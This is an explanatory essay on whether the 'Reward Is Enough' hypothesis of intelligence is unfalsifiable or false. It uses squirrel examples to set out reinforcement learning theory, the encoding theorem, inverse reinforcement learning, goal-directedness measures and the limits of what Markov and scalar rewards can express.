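# Is the "Reward Is Enough" Hypothesis Unfalsifiable or False?

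## What the hypothesis says and the two objections to it

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a theory of intelligence in animals and machines. It treats abilities such as perception, memory, planning and language as means of obtaining reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the theory in *Reward is enough* (2021), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They drew the idea from their own field, reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase the total reward it receives over time.

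Some critics have called the hypothesis meaningless, others have called it false, and at least one has called it both in the same article. A single claim can hardly be both, but "Reward Is Enough" makes several claims of very different strength, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a critic is addressing.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Under the definition that Silver and colleagues use, the environment of a squirrel's brain includes the squirrel's body and all other squirrels. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number (a "scalar"). Researchers call the stream of these numbers the reward signal, and the rule that assigns them the reward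 function. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action, or which mix of actions, it takes in each situation.

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, whereas a supervised learning system trains on examples that include the correct answers. The reward often comes late. A chess program may get none until the game ends, so it also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given position. Sutton, in an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), described this as the program's "intuitive sense of when it's winning and losing".

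Since actions have delayed effects, the agent should maximise some total and not just the next reward. The usual total is the discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a squirrel has found a nut. If it eats the nut now, its next three rewards are 5, 0 and 0. If it buries the nut, it spends energy now but eats later, when food is scarce and a nut relieves more hunger, so its rewards are −1, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, eating is worth 5 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 0) = 5 and burying is worth −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 7.1, so a squirrel that maximises the discounted sum buries the nut. With γ = 0.5, burying is worth only −1 + 0 + (0.25 × 10) = 1.5 and eating is still worth 5, so the squirrel eats the nut.

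When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected sum, which is the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Silver and colleagues also allow an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, or the average reward per step, in place of a discounted sum. An environment, a reward signal and one of these measures make up a reinforcement learning problem. Any agent that scores highly on the chosen measure is a solution, however it works internally.

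### Four claims in one paper

The hypothesis is that intelligence, along with the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in some environment, where "subserving" means being useful as a means. Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need similar abilities, plus enough language to work out from conversation that a mess is coming and enough social skill to persuade small children to make less mess.

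"Can be understood as" is mild wording, and around it the authors make at least four claims that one can accept or reject separately.

The weakest reading of the hypothesis is the encoding claim, that every behaviour maximises some reward function chosen to fit it. If an agent gets a reward each time it identifies an object correctly, it maximises its reward by identifying objects correctly, and a reward can be chosen in the same way for grammatical sentences or anything else. Silver and colleagues concede this, citing a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu on representing preferences as numbers, but say their own hypothesis is "intended to be much stronger". In the cases that interest them, the reward is for something else, such as a full stomach, and the agent develops abilities like these without being rewarded for them directly.

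The demand claim is that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment requires the abilities we call intelligence. The paper argues that the natural world is so complicated that an animal without sophisticated abilities does badly in it, so "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". Most of the paper applies this reasoning to one ability after another. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, so some of its knowledge must be innate. A human may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, may hunt or farm, and may go blind or live through a war. No brain could hold in advance the detailed knowledge needed for all these lives, so humans must learn in order to do well. An animal that eats fruit keeps encountering new trees and has to generalise from the old ones. Language helps because a creature that understands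 a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats more.

Silver and colleagues explain general intelligence the same way, on a larger scale. An agent living one long life in a varied world faces so many subgoals (foraging, fighting, fleeing) that it needs a flexible ability to achieve many kinds of goals in order to serve a single reward well. For each ability, they give a reason why it would help the agent gain reward, but they mostly don't address whether something simpler would help as much. They also don't specify how the agent works internally. They count an agent as good if it performs well at maximising cumulative reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

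The robustness claim is that many different reward signals in a rich environment would require much the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or its number of offspring, would still have to see, move and handle things. The most extreme example in "Reward Is Enough" is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone, invent machinery or found a pebble-collecting corporation. The claim covers only abilities, since a pebble collector and a squirrel would still pursue quite different ends. "Much the same" must also be read loosely, because Silver and colleagues elsewhere use differences in reward and environment to explain why bats have echolocation and whales have song. Only broad abilities such as perception and memory can stay constant,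 not the particular forms they take.

The demand claim does not depend on learning, since an agent that maximised reward because an engineer had programmed its every move would satisfy it just as well. The learning conjecture adds that powerful agents that learn from reward in rich environments will in practice develop general intelligence. "Reward Is Enough" itself calls this a conjecture. It offers no theoretical guarantee about sample efficiency (how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance) and grants that one can construct environments in which learning fails. As evidence, it cites agents that learned to play Atari video games, to grip objects with a robot arm and, in the case of DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play Go and chess, but it describes these environments as far narrower than those that natural intelligence faces.

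The demand claim could be true even if the learning conjecture is false. Perhaps an agent that minimised hunger perfectly would need language, but no agent that began with random movements and learned only from hunger would acquire language in a reasonable time. Sutton made a similar distinction a few months after the paper came out. When Hanson asked whether the paper should explain how an agent builds internal models of the world, Sutton answered that it could not, because it was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

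Silver and Sutton have since founded companies that pursue the learning conjecture as a research programme. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's startup, valued at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

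### The older reward hypothesis

A footnote in the 2021 paper distinguishes its hypothesis from another of Sutton's with nearly the same name, the reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Under the reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number received from outside. The reward-is-enough hypothesis instead concerns, in the footnote's words, "the abilities that arise implicitly from the pursuit of any one such goal".

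The reward hypothesis and the reward-is-enough hypothesis do not imply each other. If some human purpose cannot be expressed as a single number, the reward hypothesis is false, but hunger may still be expressible as a number, and a squirrel may still need all its intelligence to keep hunger down. Even if every purpose can be expressed this way, an agent pursuing any one of them might learn only a few narrow skills and no general intelligence. Precup and Singh kept the two hypotheses separate in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), written with David Abel and others. Its results concern which tasks Markov rewards can express. A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step, not on the whole history. The conclusion mentions the reward-is-enough hypothesis as a "newer hypothesis" for later study, and calls for research into whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition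 as well as the right behaviour.

### One objective or many

Silver and colleagues oppose the view that each ability needs its own objective. Much AI research has proceeded that way. Researchers framed perception as segmenting images and recognising objects, language as parsing, tagging parts of speech and detecting sentiment, and social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Research on Go also began with separate work on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, before AlphaZero replaced all of these with a single reward for winning.

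Silver and colleagues see two drawbacks in giving each ability a separate objective. First, the objective doesn't explain why the ability matters. A system can be set the task of telling crocodiles from logs without any indication of why the distinction is important, whereas an animal needs it to survive. Second, the many separate modules then have to be combined. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, makes the second point from experience, saying that work on separate problems brought great progress in specialised areas but that the results were very difficult to combine. The slides also call the paper a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might have been a better title.

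"Reward Is Enough" also rejects several other candidates for a single objective. It argues that learning to predict observations helps an agent understand its experience but does not tell it what to do. It also argues that imitating people may confine a system to what people already do, and that a large data set of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. It does not treat natural selection as a rival, because reproductive success counts as another reward signal in its framework.

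### Empty or false

The main criticisms form a dilemma, and one half of it is that the hypothesis is empty. If every behaviour maximises some reward function, then saying that a squirrel maximises reward tells us nothing about squirrels. Even a reward of zero at every step would do, since every policy is optimal for it, as Abel and Herrmann (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton and his co-authors reply that they mean something stronger, but an animal's reward function can't be observed, and whoever proposes one can revise it until it fits. The neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland, who admired the paper, said in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* that it neglected the attachment that leads animals to risk their lives for their young, and suggested that extending reward to "me-and-mine" would solve the problem. A critic will ask what behaviour could not be explained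 this way. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint that rewards internal to the agent "lack testability" and can only explain observations after the fact. Sutton himself told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), found the thesis circular and "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

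If the hypothesis instead claims that trial and error with a reward will in fact produce general intelligence, critics say the evidence does not support it. Roitblat argues that reward can only select among options that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much it would gain by doing so. In AI, human designers supply the options. Roitblat cites AlphaZero, whose makers gave it the rules of its games and a method for searching through moves. He told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough given unlimited time, but so might an infinite number of monkeys at typewriters. The same article notes that a reinforcement learner may need centuries' worth of play to master one computer game. Brains also seem to learn some things without reward. According to a forum post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, low-level sensory processing appears to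 learn purely by prediction. A defender can answer that the designers' contributions and the predictive learning all ultimately serve reward. The critics think this answer gives up the claim about how intelligence comes about and keeps only the claim that no observation could contradict.

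## How any behaviour can be given a reward that it maximises

The encoding claim is a theorem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves it in a few lines in an appendix, though the paper is mainly about a different problem, in which agents score well on a badly chosen reward while doing badly at what their designers wanted.

### The proof

Take an environment with a finite number of situations, called states, and a finite number of actions. The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. There is no reward yet. Now take any policy, sensible or not, and define a reward to fit it:

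R(s, a) = 0 if the policy ever takes action a in state s

R(s, a) = −1 if it never does

No reward is above 0, so no discounted sum of rewards can be above 0. An agent that follows the policy takes only actions that the policy allows, so it receives 0 at every step and its total is 0. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal.

If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, then it is also the only optimal policy, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because any departure from it reduces the total reward. (Strictly speaking, another policy can tie with it by differing only in states that the agent never reaches.) A policy that involves chance is still optimal, but it isn't the only optimal one. A squirrel that turns left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time earns 0, but so does a squirrel that always turns left.

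Since this reward depends only on the current state and action, it is a Markov reward. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and others with an earlier version from 2018, in which policies and rewards depend on the whole history.

A squirrel that always walks away from nuts can be given a reward that it maximises. At each step it comes across one nut and can eat it, bury it or walk away. The reward is 0 for walking away and −1 for eating or burying. With a discount rate of 0.9, always walking away earns 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0. Eating or burying only the third nut earns 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81. Eating every nut earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Always walking away therefore earns the highest possible total, even though the squirrel starves, because death adds no further rewards and the total stays at 0.

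The choice of numbers matters, though. Suppose the squirrel instead gets +1 for each nut it refuses and 0 for each nut it eats, and starves after five refusals in a row. If it always refuses, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.1, and dies. If it refuses four nuts, eats the fifth and repeats this pattern for ever, it collects about 8.4. A squirrel that maximises this reward therefore has to eat, so that it lives to refuse more nuts. The version with 0 and −1 avoids the problem because a longer life can never raise the total.

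### Reading a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe an agent's behaviour and try to work out what reward it is actually maximising, rather than construct any reward that fits, as the proof does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy.

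The extreme case is the reward of zero at every step, which makes every policy optimal. This follows from the general condition that a reward must meet in order to fit a policy π:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Under the condition, the agent can never gain by departing from its policy for one step. If all rewards are zero, both sides are zero, so the condition always holds. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ng and Russell were the first to notice this. It is still a standard caveat in the field. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the task as ill-posed and gives the zero reward as an example.

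The zero reward is less informative than the reward in the proof. The reward built for the nut-avoiding squirrel penalises eating, so it does not fit a squirrel that eats, while the zero reward fits both. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies tie. But if rewards can depend on actions, it does not rule out a reward that penalises every departure from the observed behaviour.

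A better remedy is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh (2016) proposed this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, five years before Singh co-wrote "Reward Is Enough". In one of their examples, a psychologist studying a mouse can rearrange the maze. Similarly, a squirrel that leaves nuts alone on open ground might be avoiding the nuts, or it might be avoiding open ground, where hawks can see it. The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone puts a nut under a bush.

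Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any environment on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward, apart from some mostly harmless ambiguity. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward of zero in every state is also consistent with every experiment, because an agent that doesn't care what happens might behave exactly like one that does.

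This result relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that rewards are assigned to states, not actions, so the reward in Skalse and colleagues' proof is not generally available. The second is that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

Real animals and people do not behave optimally, and the problem gets much worse once we stop assuming that they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. They proved that for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy in question.

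A squirrel that walks away from nuts may dislike nuts and be good at avoiding them, love nuts and pick the worst available action every time, or want nothing and act from fixed habit. Its behaviour fits all three explanations. Observing it in more environments doesn't help us choose between them, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward acts identically everywhere to one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward.

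Preferring the simplest explanation of a behaviour does not rule out a reward constructed to fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into a reward that is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Combining this reward with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward gives an explanation about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits the behaviour, and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

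The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured this and did not prove it. A realistic planner has to record the size of each human bias. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and it does so more for some goods than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that anyone who infers wants from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They thought that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

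When a squirrel passes up a nut, a defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can either revise the squirrel's reward or blame its planning. Silver and colleagues write about maximising reward, which on its face leaves no room for bad planning, but they also grant that any real agent has limited memory, and that a lion may attack while the agent is still working out whether to run. A real squirrel will therefore fall short of the maximum, and unless someone says in advance how far short it may fall, even a fixed reward rules out very little behaviour.

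### Why a reward that copies behaviour explains nothing

The reward in the proof is a copy of the behaviour. For each state it lists the actions the agent might take, which the policy already contains, so nobody could write the reward down without first knowing what the agent does. Using the reward to explain the behaviour is therefore circular: the squirrel walks away from nuts because it would otherwise lose a point, and it would lose the point because walking away is what it does.

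The same trick works for things that hardly seem to have goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah about a creature that just twitches. If the creature gets a utility of 1 for doing exactly what it does, it counts as a perfect maximiser. Knowing that it maximises utility does not help predict its next twitch.

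A reward copied from behaviour is as long as the behaviour and has no entry for states that nobody has observed. An ordinary reward function can do better. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell regarded the reward as the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. "Relieve hunger" is much shorter than a list of everything a squirrel does in a year. It still applies if the squirrel moves to a forest with different trees, and someone who knew about the new trees could use it to predict what the squirrel would do there.

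### How limits on the reward restore content

The encoding claim is trivial because it allows any reward function. A small calculation illustrates how much changes when only simple reward functions are allowed.

Suppose a squirrel has 20 possible states and 4 possible actions in each. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are 4²⁰ such policies, or about 1.1 trillion. If rewards must be describable in 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. With the environment, the discount rate and the rule for breaking ties all fixed, each description leads to a single policy. Maximising a permitted reward can therefore produce at most 1,024 of the 1.1 trillion policies, and a policy picked at random has less than one chance in a billion of being among them.

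A reward that copies the behaviour needs 40 bits here, two for each of the 20 states to name one of four actions. Forty bits can describe 2⁴⁰ rewards, which equals the number of possible policies, 4²⁰. A defender allowed 40 bits can therefore fit every policy, and the claim again rules none out. Each bit below 40 at least halves the share of policies the claim permits.

The assumptions held fixed in this calculation matter as much as the 10 bits. Without a rule for breaking ties, the zero reward fits every policy, because every policy maximises it. If the environment can be revised, someone can explain a squirrel that avoids nuts by supposing that an unseen hawk sits above each one. The scheme for describing rewards must also be settled before anyone looks at the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one can always invent a language in which a favoured explanation is a single character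 long. Similarly, someone who had already watched the squirrel could let ten zeros stand for the reward for doing exactly what it did.

This is compatible with their result that we cannot use simplicity to infer what an agent wants. Suppose a squirrel behaves in the best way for relieving hunger. Its behaviour then has a short description, "whatever the best policy for relieving hunger would do", which we can turn into a reward for behaving that way. We can't use simplicity to choose between this reward and one for relieving hunger. But most of the 1.1 trillion policies fit neither reward, so the claim that the squirrel maximises some simple reward could still have been false.

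Researchers who try to measure whether AI systems pursue goals face the same difficulty, and they have tried other limits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that can prevent reward from depending on the system's own actions. Imagine a squirrel that is either at a nut or away from it, and at each step can stay or move. It always moves. A reward that depends on actions can fit this behaviour by giving −1 for staying. Now let the reward depend only on where the squirrel ends up. If one place gives more reward than the other, the squirrel should stay there once it arrives. Always moving is optimal only if both places give the same reward, which makes every behaviour optimal. However, enlarging the state can undo the restriction. If the state includes the squirrel's last action, a reward that depends only on the state can again fit its behaviour, and if the state includes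 hunger that rises and falls, going back and forth may be optimal.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, as a stand-in for simple ones. The method assigns random rewards to a few of the possible steps, in one version 1% of them, and finds an optimal policy. A policy scores higher if it is found more often with sparse rewards than with random rewards in general. For the squirrel with 20 states and 4 actions, the reward in Skalse and colleagues' proof is −1 for 60 of the 80 combinations of state and action. A reward for eating would be non-zero only for the few combinations in which the squirrel eats.

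Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and they find problems with both behavioural approaches and approaches that look inside the system. If they are right, the choice of 10 bits, or of which variables to leave out, is partly up to the observer. That seems tolerable for testing the reward-is-enough hypothesis, as long as its defenders set these limits before they see the behaviour and don't change them afterwards.

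### What the authors' reply commits them to

Silver and colleagues contrast encoding with their "much stronger" claim that abilities will "implicitly arise" when an agent maximises one of many possible rewards, each corresponding to some practical goal. This reply commits them to requiring that the reward be simple and that nobody chose it to induce the ability in question.

"Reward Is Enough" does not define "simple", although its question is whether "a single, simple reward-based goal" could underlie all the abilities associated with intelligence. How simple a reward is depends largely on the vocabulary used to describe it. "One point for each round pebble collected" is short in English, but it would be very long as a rule about patterns of light reaching a camera. The obvious choice is to describe rewards in terms of things in the environment, such as pebbles and stomachs. A critic should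 insist on the same vocabulary for every example.

The ban on rewards chosen to induce the ability is harder to apply literally, since two people could choose the same reward for different reasons. A more workable version is that the rule for the reward must be statable without mentioning the ability. If the ability is language, relief from hunger passes this test and a point for every grammatical sentence fails it. A reward that fails for one ability can pass for another, so rewarding grammatical sentences might be a fair test of whether social intelligence arises unprompted.

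The zero reward satisfies both restrictions, because it is as simple as a reward can be and no one would choose it to induce any behaviour. Yet an agent can maximise it by doing nothing. So not every simple reward demands intelligence, and "Reward Is Enough" claims only that many do. Judging that claim requires evidence about particular rewards and environments, which the encoding theorem does not provide.

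Some of the rewards that "Reward Is Enough" allows are also hard to reconcile with the restrictions. It counts human feedback as reward, including a thumbs-up from someone who can't define a goal but recognises it when they see it. A rule that reproduced such a person's judgements would not be simple. If the person gives a thumbs-up to well-formed sentences, this is the kind of reward that the paper set aside when it conceded the encoding claim. Its kitchen robot is a borderline case, since a footnote suggests that occasional human inspection could determine the robot's reward for cleanliness. The inspector doesn't reward the robot for talking to children, so any language it learned would have arisen in the way that the hypothesis requires. But the inspector has to tell clean plates from dirty ones to give a score, so the reward already depends on some of the perception that the robot is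 supposed to develop.

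## Goals that a reward signal cannot express

A reward can make any single behaviour optimal, but a goal usually ranks many behaviours. Someone who wants a squirrel to store a winter's worth of nuts also thinks that storing half as many is better than storing none. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the whole ranking matters because learning agents rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment. If a reward ranks the mediocre policies wrongly, an agent that just misses the best policy may settle on a terrible one.

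### Twelve rankings out of 24

Skalse and colleagues give a small example in which rewards can produce only half of the possible rankings of four policies. The example can be retold with a squirrel and two trees, an oak and a beech. The squirrel starts in either tree with equal probability, and at each step it chooses which tree to be in next. The discount rate is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to always choose the oak, always choose the beech, stay in the current tree, or switch trees at every step.

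Four policies can be strictly ranked in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. Any of the four policies can come first, but the other three cannot then be ranked in every possible order.

An equation explains the count. If V is a policy's expected discounted reward, then whatever rewards we assign to the choices in each tree,

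V(oak) + V(beech) = 1.5 × V(stay) + 0.5 × V(switch)

The average of "oak" and "beech" therefore always lies between "stay" and "switch", three times as close to "stay" as to "switch". "Oak" and "beech" can't both rank above the other two policies, which excludes four rankings, or both rank below them, which excludes four more. The extra weight on "stay" excludes the last four. For example, the ranking oak, switch, beech, stay would put the average of "oak" and "beech" more than halfway from "stay" up to "switch", but the equation puts it only a quarter of the way up.

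Some of the excluded rankings are sensible. A photographer who doesn't know where the squirrel started, but wants to know which tree to point the camera at, would prefer "oak" and "beech" to the other two policies. No reward function on these states and actions produces this ranking. So while every behaviour maximises some Markov reward, the claim that a Markov reward captures a given goal can be false.

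### Three ways to define a task

Abel, Precup, Singh and four co-authors studied the problem more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent whom she can influence only through reward. Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). In either ranking, she can leave some pairs unranked. They proved that each kind of definition allows some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

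For the first kind, suppose a task has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is also optimal, even though Alice rejects it. A more natural example from the paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Another of its examples seems less troubling. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always earn the same reward, so Alice can't use reward to accept one and reject the other.

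The two-action example also applies to rankings of policies, since Alice can rank the two acceptable policies equal first and the others below them. More generally, two nearly identical policies are unlikely to fall at opposite ends of a ranking based on reward.

A taste for variety is a simple case of the third kind. Suppose a squirrel eats two things, each a nut or a berry, and Alice prefers a nut followed by a berry to two nuts or two berries. A reward that depends only on what the squirrel is eating now cannot express this preference, because berries would have to earn more than nuts for nut–berry to beat nut–nut, and nuts would have to earn more than berries for nut–berry to beat berry–berry.

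These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and his co-authors drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets were expressible under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different amounts of reward as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

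### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They were dissatisfied with defining goals as policies, because an agent whose goal is already a policy has little left to work out. They consider one policy better than another if, from some time onwards, the goal always favours the histories the first policy is likely to produce over those the second is likely to produce.

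A Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the goal either favours one or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
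- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

A group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of the pooled judgements favour response 1 over response 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1. No single reward can fit all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for 1 than for 2, higher for 2 than for 3, and higher for 3 than for 1.

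The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on choice under uncertainty in the 1940s. Together they guarantee a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history so that better gambles have higher expected utility. That is already enough to construct a reward. If the agent has had history h and then experiences step t, let its reward be the change in utility:

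r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Suppose eating nothing has a utility of 0, a nut 1, a nut and then a berry 3, and two nuts 1.5. The squirrel gets a reward of 1 for its first nut, and then 2 if it eats a berry or 0.5 if it eats another nut. The rewards add up to 3 or 1.5, the utility of the whole meal, because the intermediate utilities cancel out. This works for a history of any length.

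The disadvantage is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. As Bowling and colleagues point out, an agent with limited memory might not be able to calculate it. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it guarantees that utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t now comes before h. The reward r(t) depends only on the current step, and γ(t) is a discount rate that may vary from step to step. The squirrel's taste for variety breaks this rule. If a nut alone and a berry alone are both worth 1, then putting a nut before each of them must leave them equal, but a nut and a berry are worth 3 and two nuts only 1.5.

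Bowling and colleagues traced the earlier counterexamples to different causes. Requiring opposite actions in two states violates the fifth axiom. Preferring one of two policies that differ only in an unreachable state violates none of the axioms, but conflicts with their assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce. Abel and others later showed that adding information to the state can resolve the case of opposite actions. If the squirrel's state records what it last ate, a Markov reward can be larger when it eats something different. A goal that violates one of the first four axioms is harder to accommodate, because even a reward that depends on the entire history cannot express it as an expected sum.

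### Adding up several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) criticize the reward-is-enough hypothesis itself. Silver and his co-authors had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that such combinations miss some of the trade-offs an agent might want, and that the agent should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective.

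Suppose a squirrel must choose where to spend the winter. The wood has 10 units of food and no water, the lake has 10 units of water and no food, and the valley has 4 of each. If each place's score is a weighted sum of its food and water, with nonnegative weights f and w, then the wood scores 10f, the lake 10w and the valley 4f + 4w. The higher of the wood's and lake's scores is at least their average, 5f + 5w, which is more than the valley's score unless both weights are zero. So no such weighted sum ranks the valley above both the wood and the lake, although the squirrel would survive only in the valley.

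Scoring each place by the smaller of the two amounts does pick the valley, which scores 4 while the wood and the lake score 0. The smaller amount is also a single number, so this example counts against the weighted sum, not against scalar reward in general. An environment that kept track of both totals could give the squirrel this number as its reward at the end of winter.

The squirrel could also toss a coin to choose between the wood and the lake. On average it would get 5 units of food and 5 of water, more of both than in the valley. Whether this is an improvement depends on when we take the minimum. If we average the amounts first, the coin toss scores 5 and beats the valley. If we take the minimum for each outcome and then average, it scores 0, because the squirrel dies of thirst in the wood or of hunger by the lake.

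A reward can express the average of the minimum, which is an ordinary expected utility, though the reward may need memory. It cannot express the minimum of the averages, which violates independence. The wood and the lake both score 0 on this measure, so independence requires that swapping one for the other in a coin toss leave the score unchanged. But a coin toss between the lake and the wood scores 5, while one with the wood as both outcomes scores 0.

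Skalse and Abate proved that when a goal depends on the expected totals of several rewards, a Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the goal is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximizing the smallest expected total and strict priorities such as "be as safe as possible, and consider food only to break ties". Whatever weight safety gets, a large enough gain in food will outweigh a small enough loss of safety. A large enough weight on safety does work if the squirrel has only finitely many options, but policies that involve chance provide infinitely many. Strict priorities violate continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for goals of this kind.

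A single scalar reward can also fail to express a limit on risk. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Say that foraging every day carries a 10% risk of death over the season, staying in the burrow carries none, and the limit is 5%. The best policy might be to forage on a random half of the days. But any scalar reward that makes this random policy optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal, such as foraging every day, which exceeds the limit. A vector of rewards can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, including sets that no single reward can pick out, some vector of Markov rewards picks out that set.

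### Risk and possibility

Silver and his co-authors also wrote that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true if the reward can depend on history, which their definition of reward as "a special scalar observation" does not rule out. Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards cannot represent these utilities.

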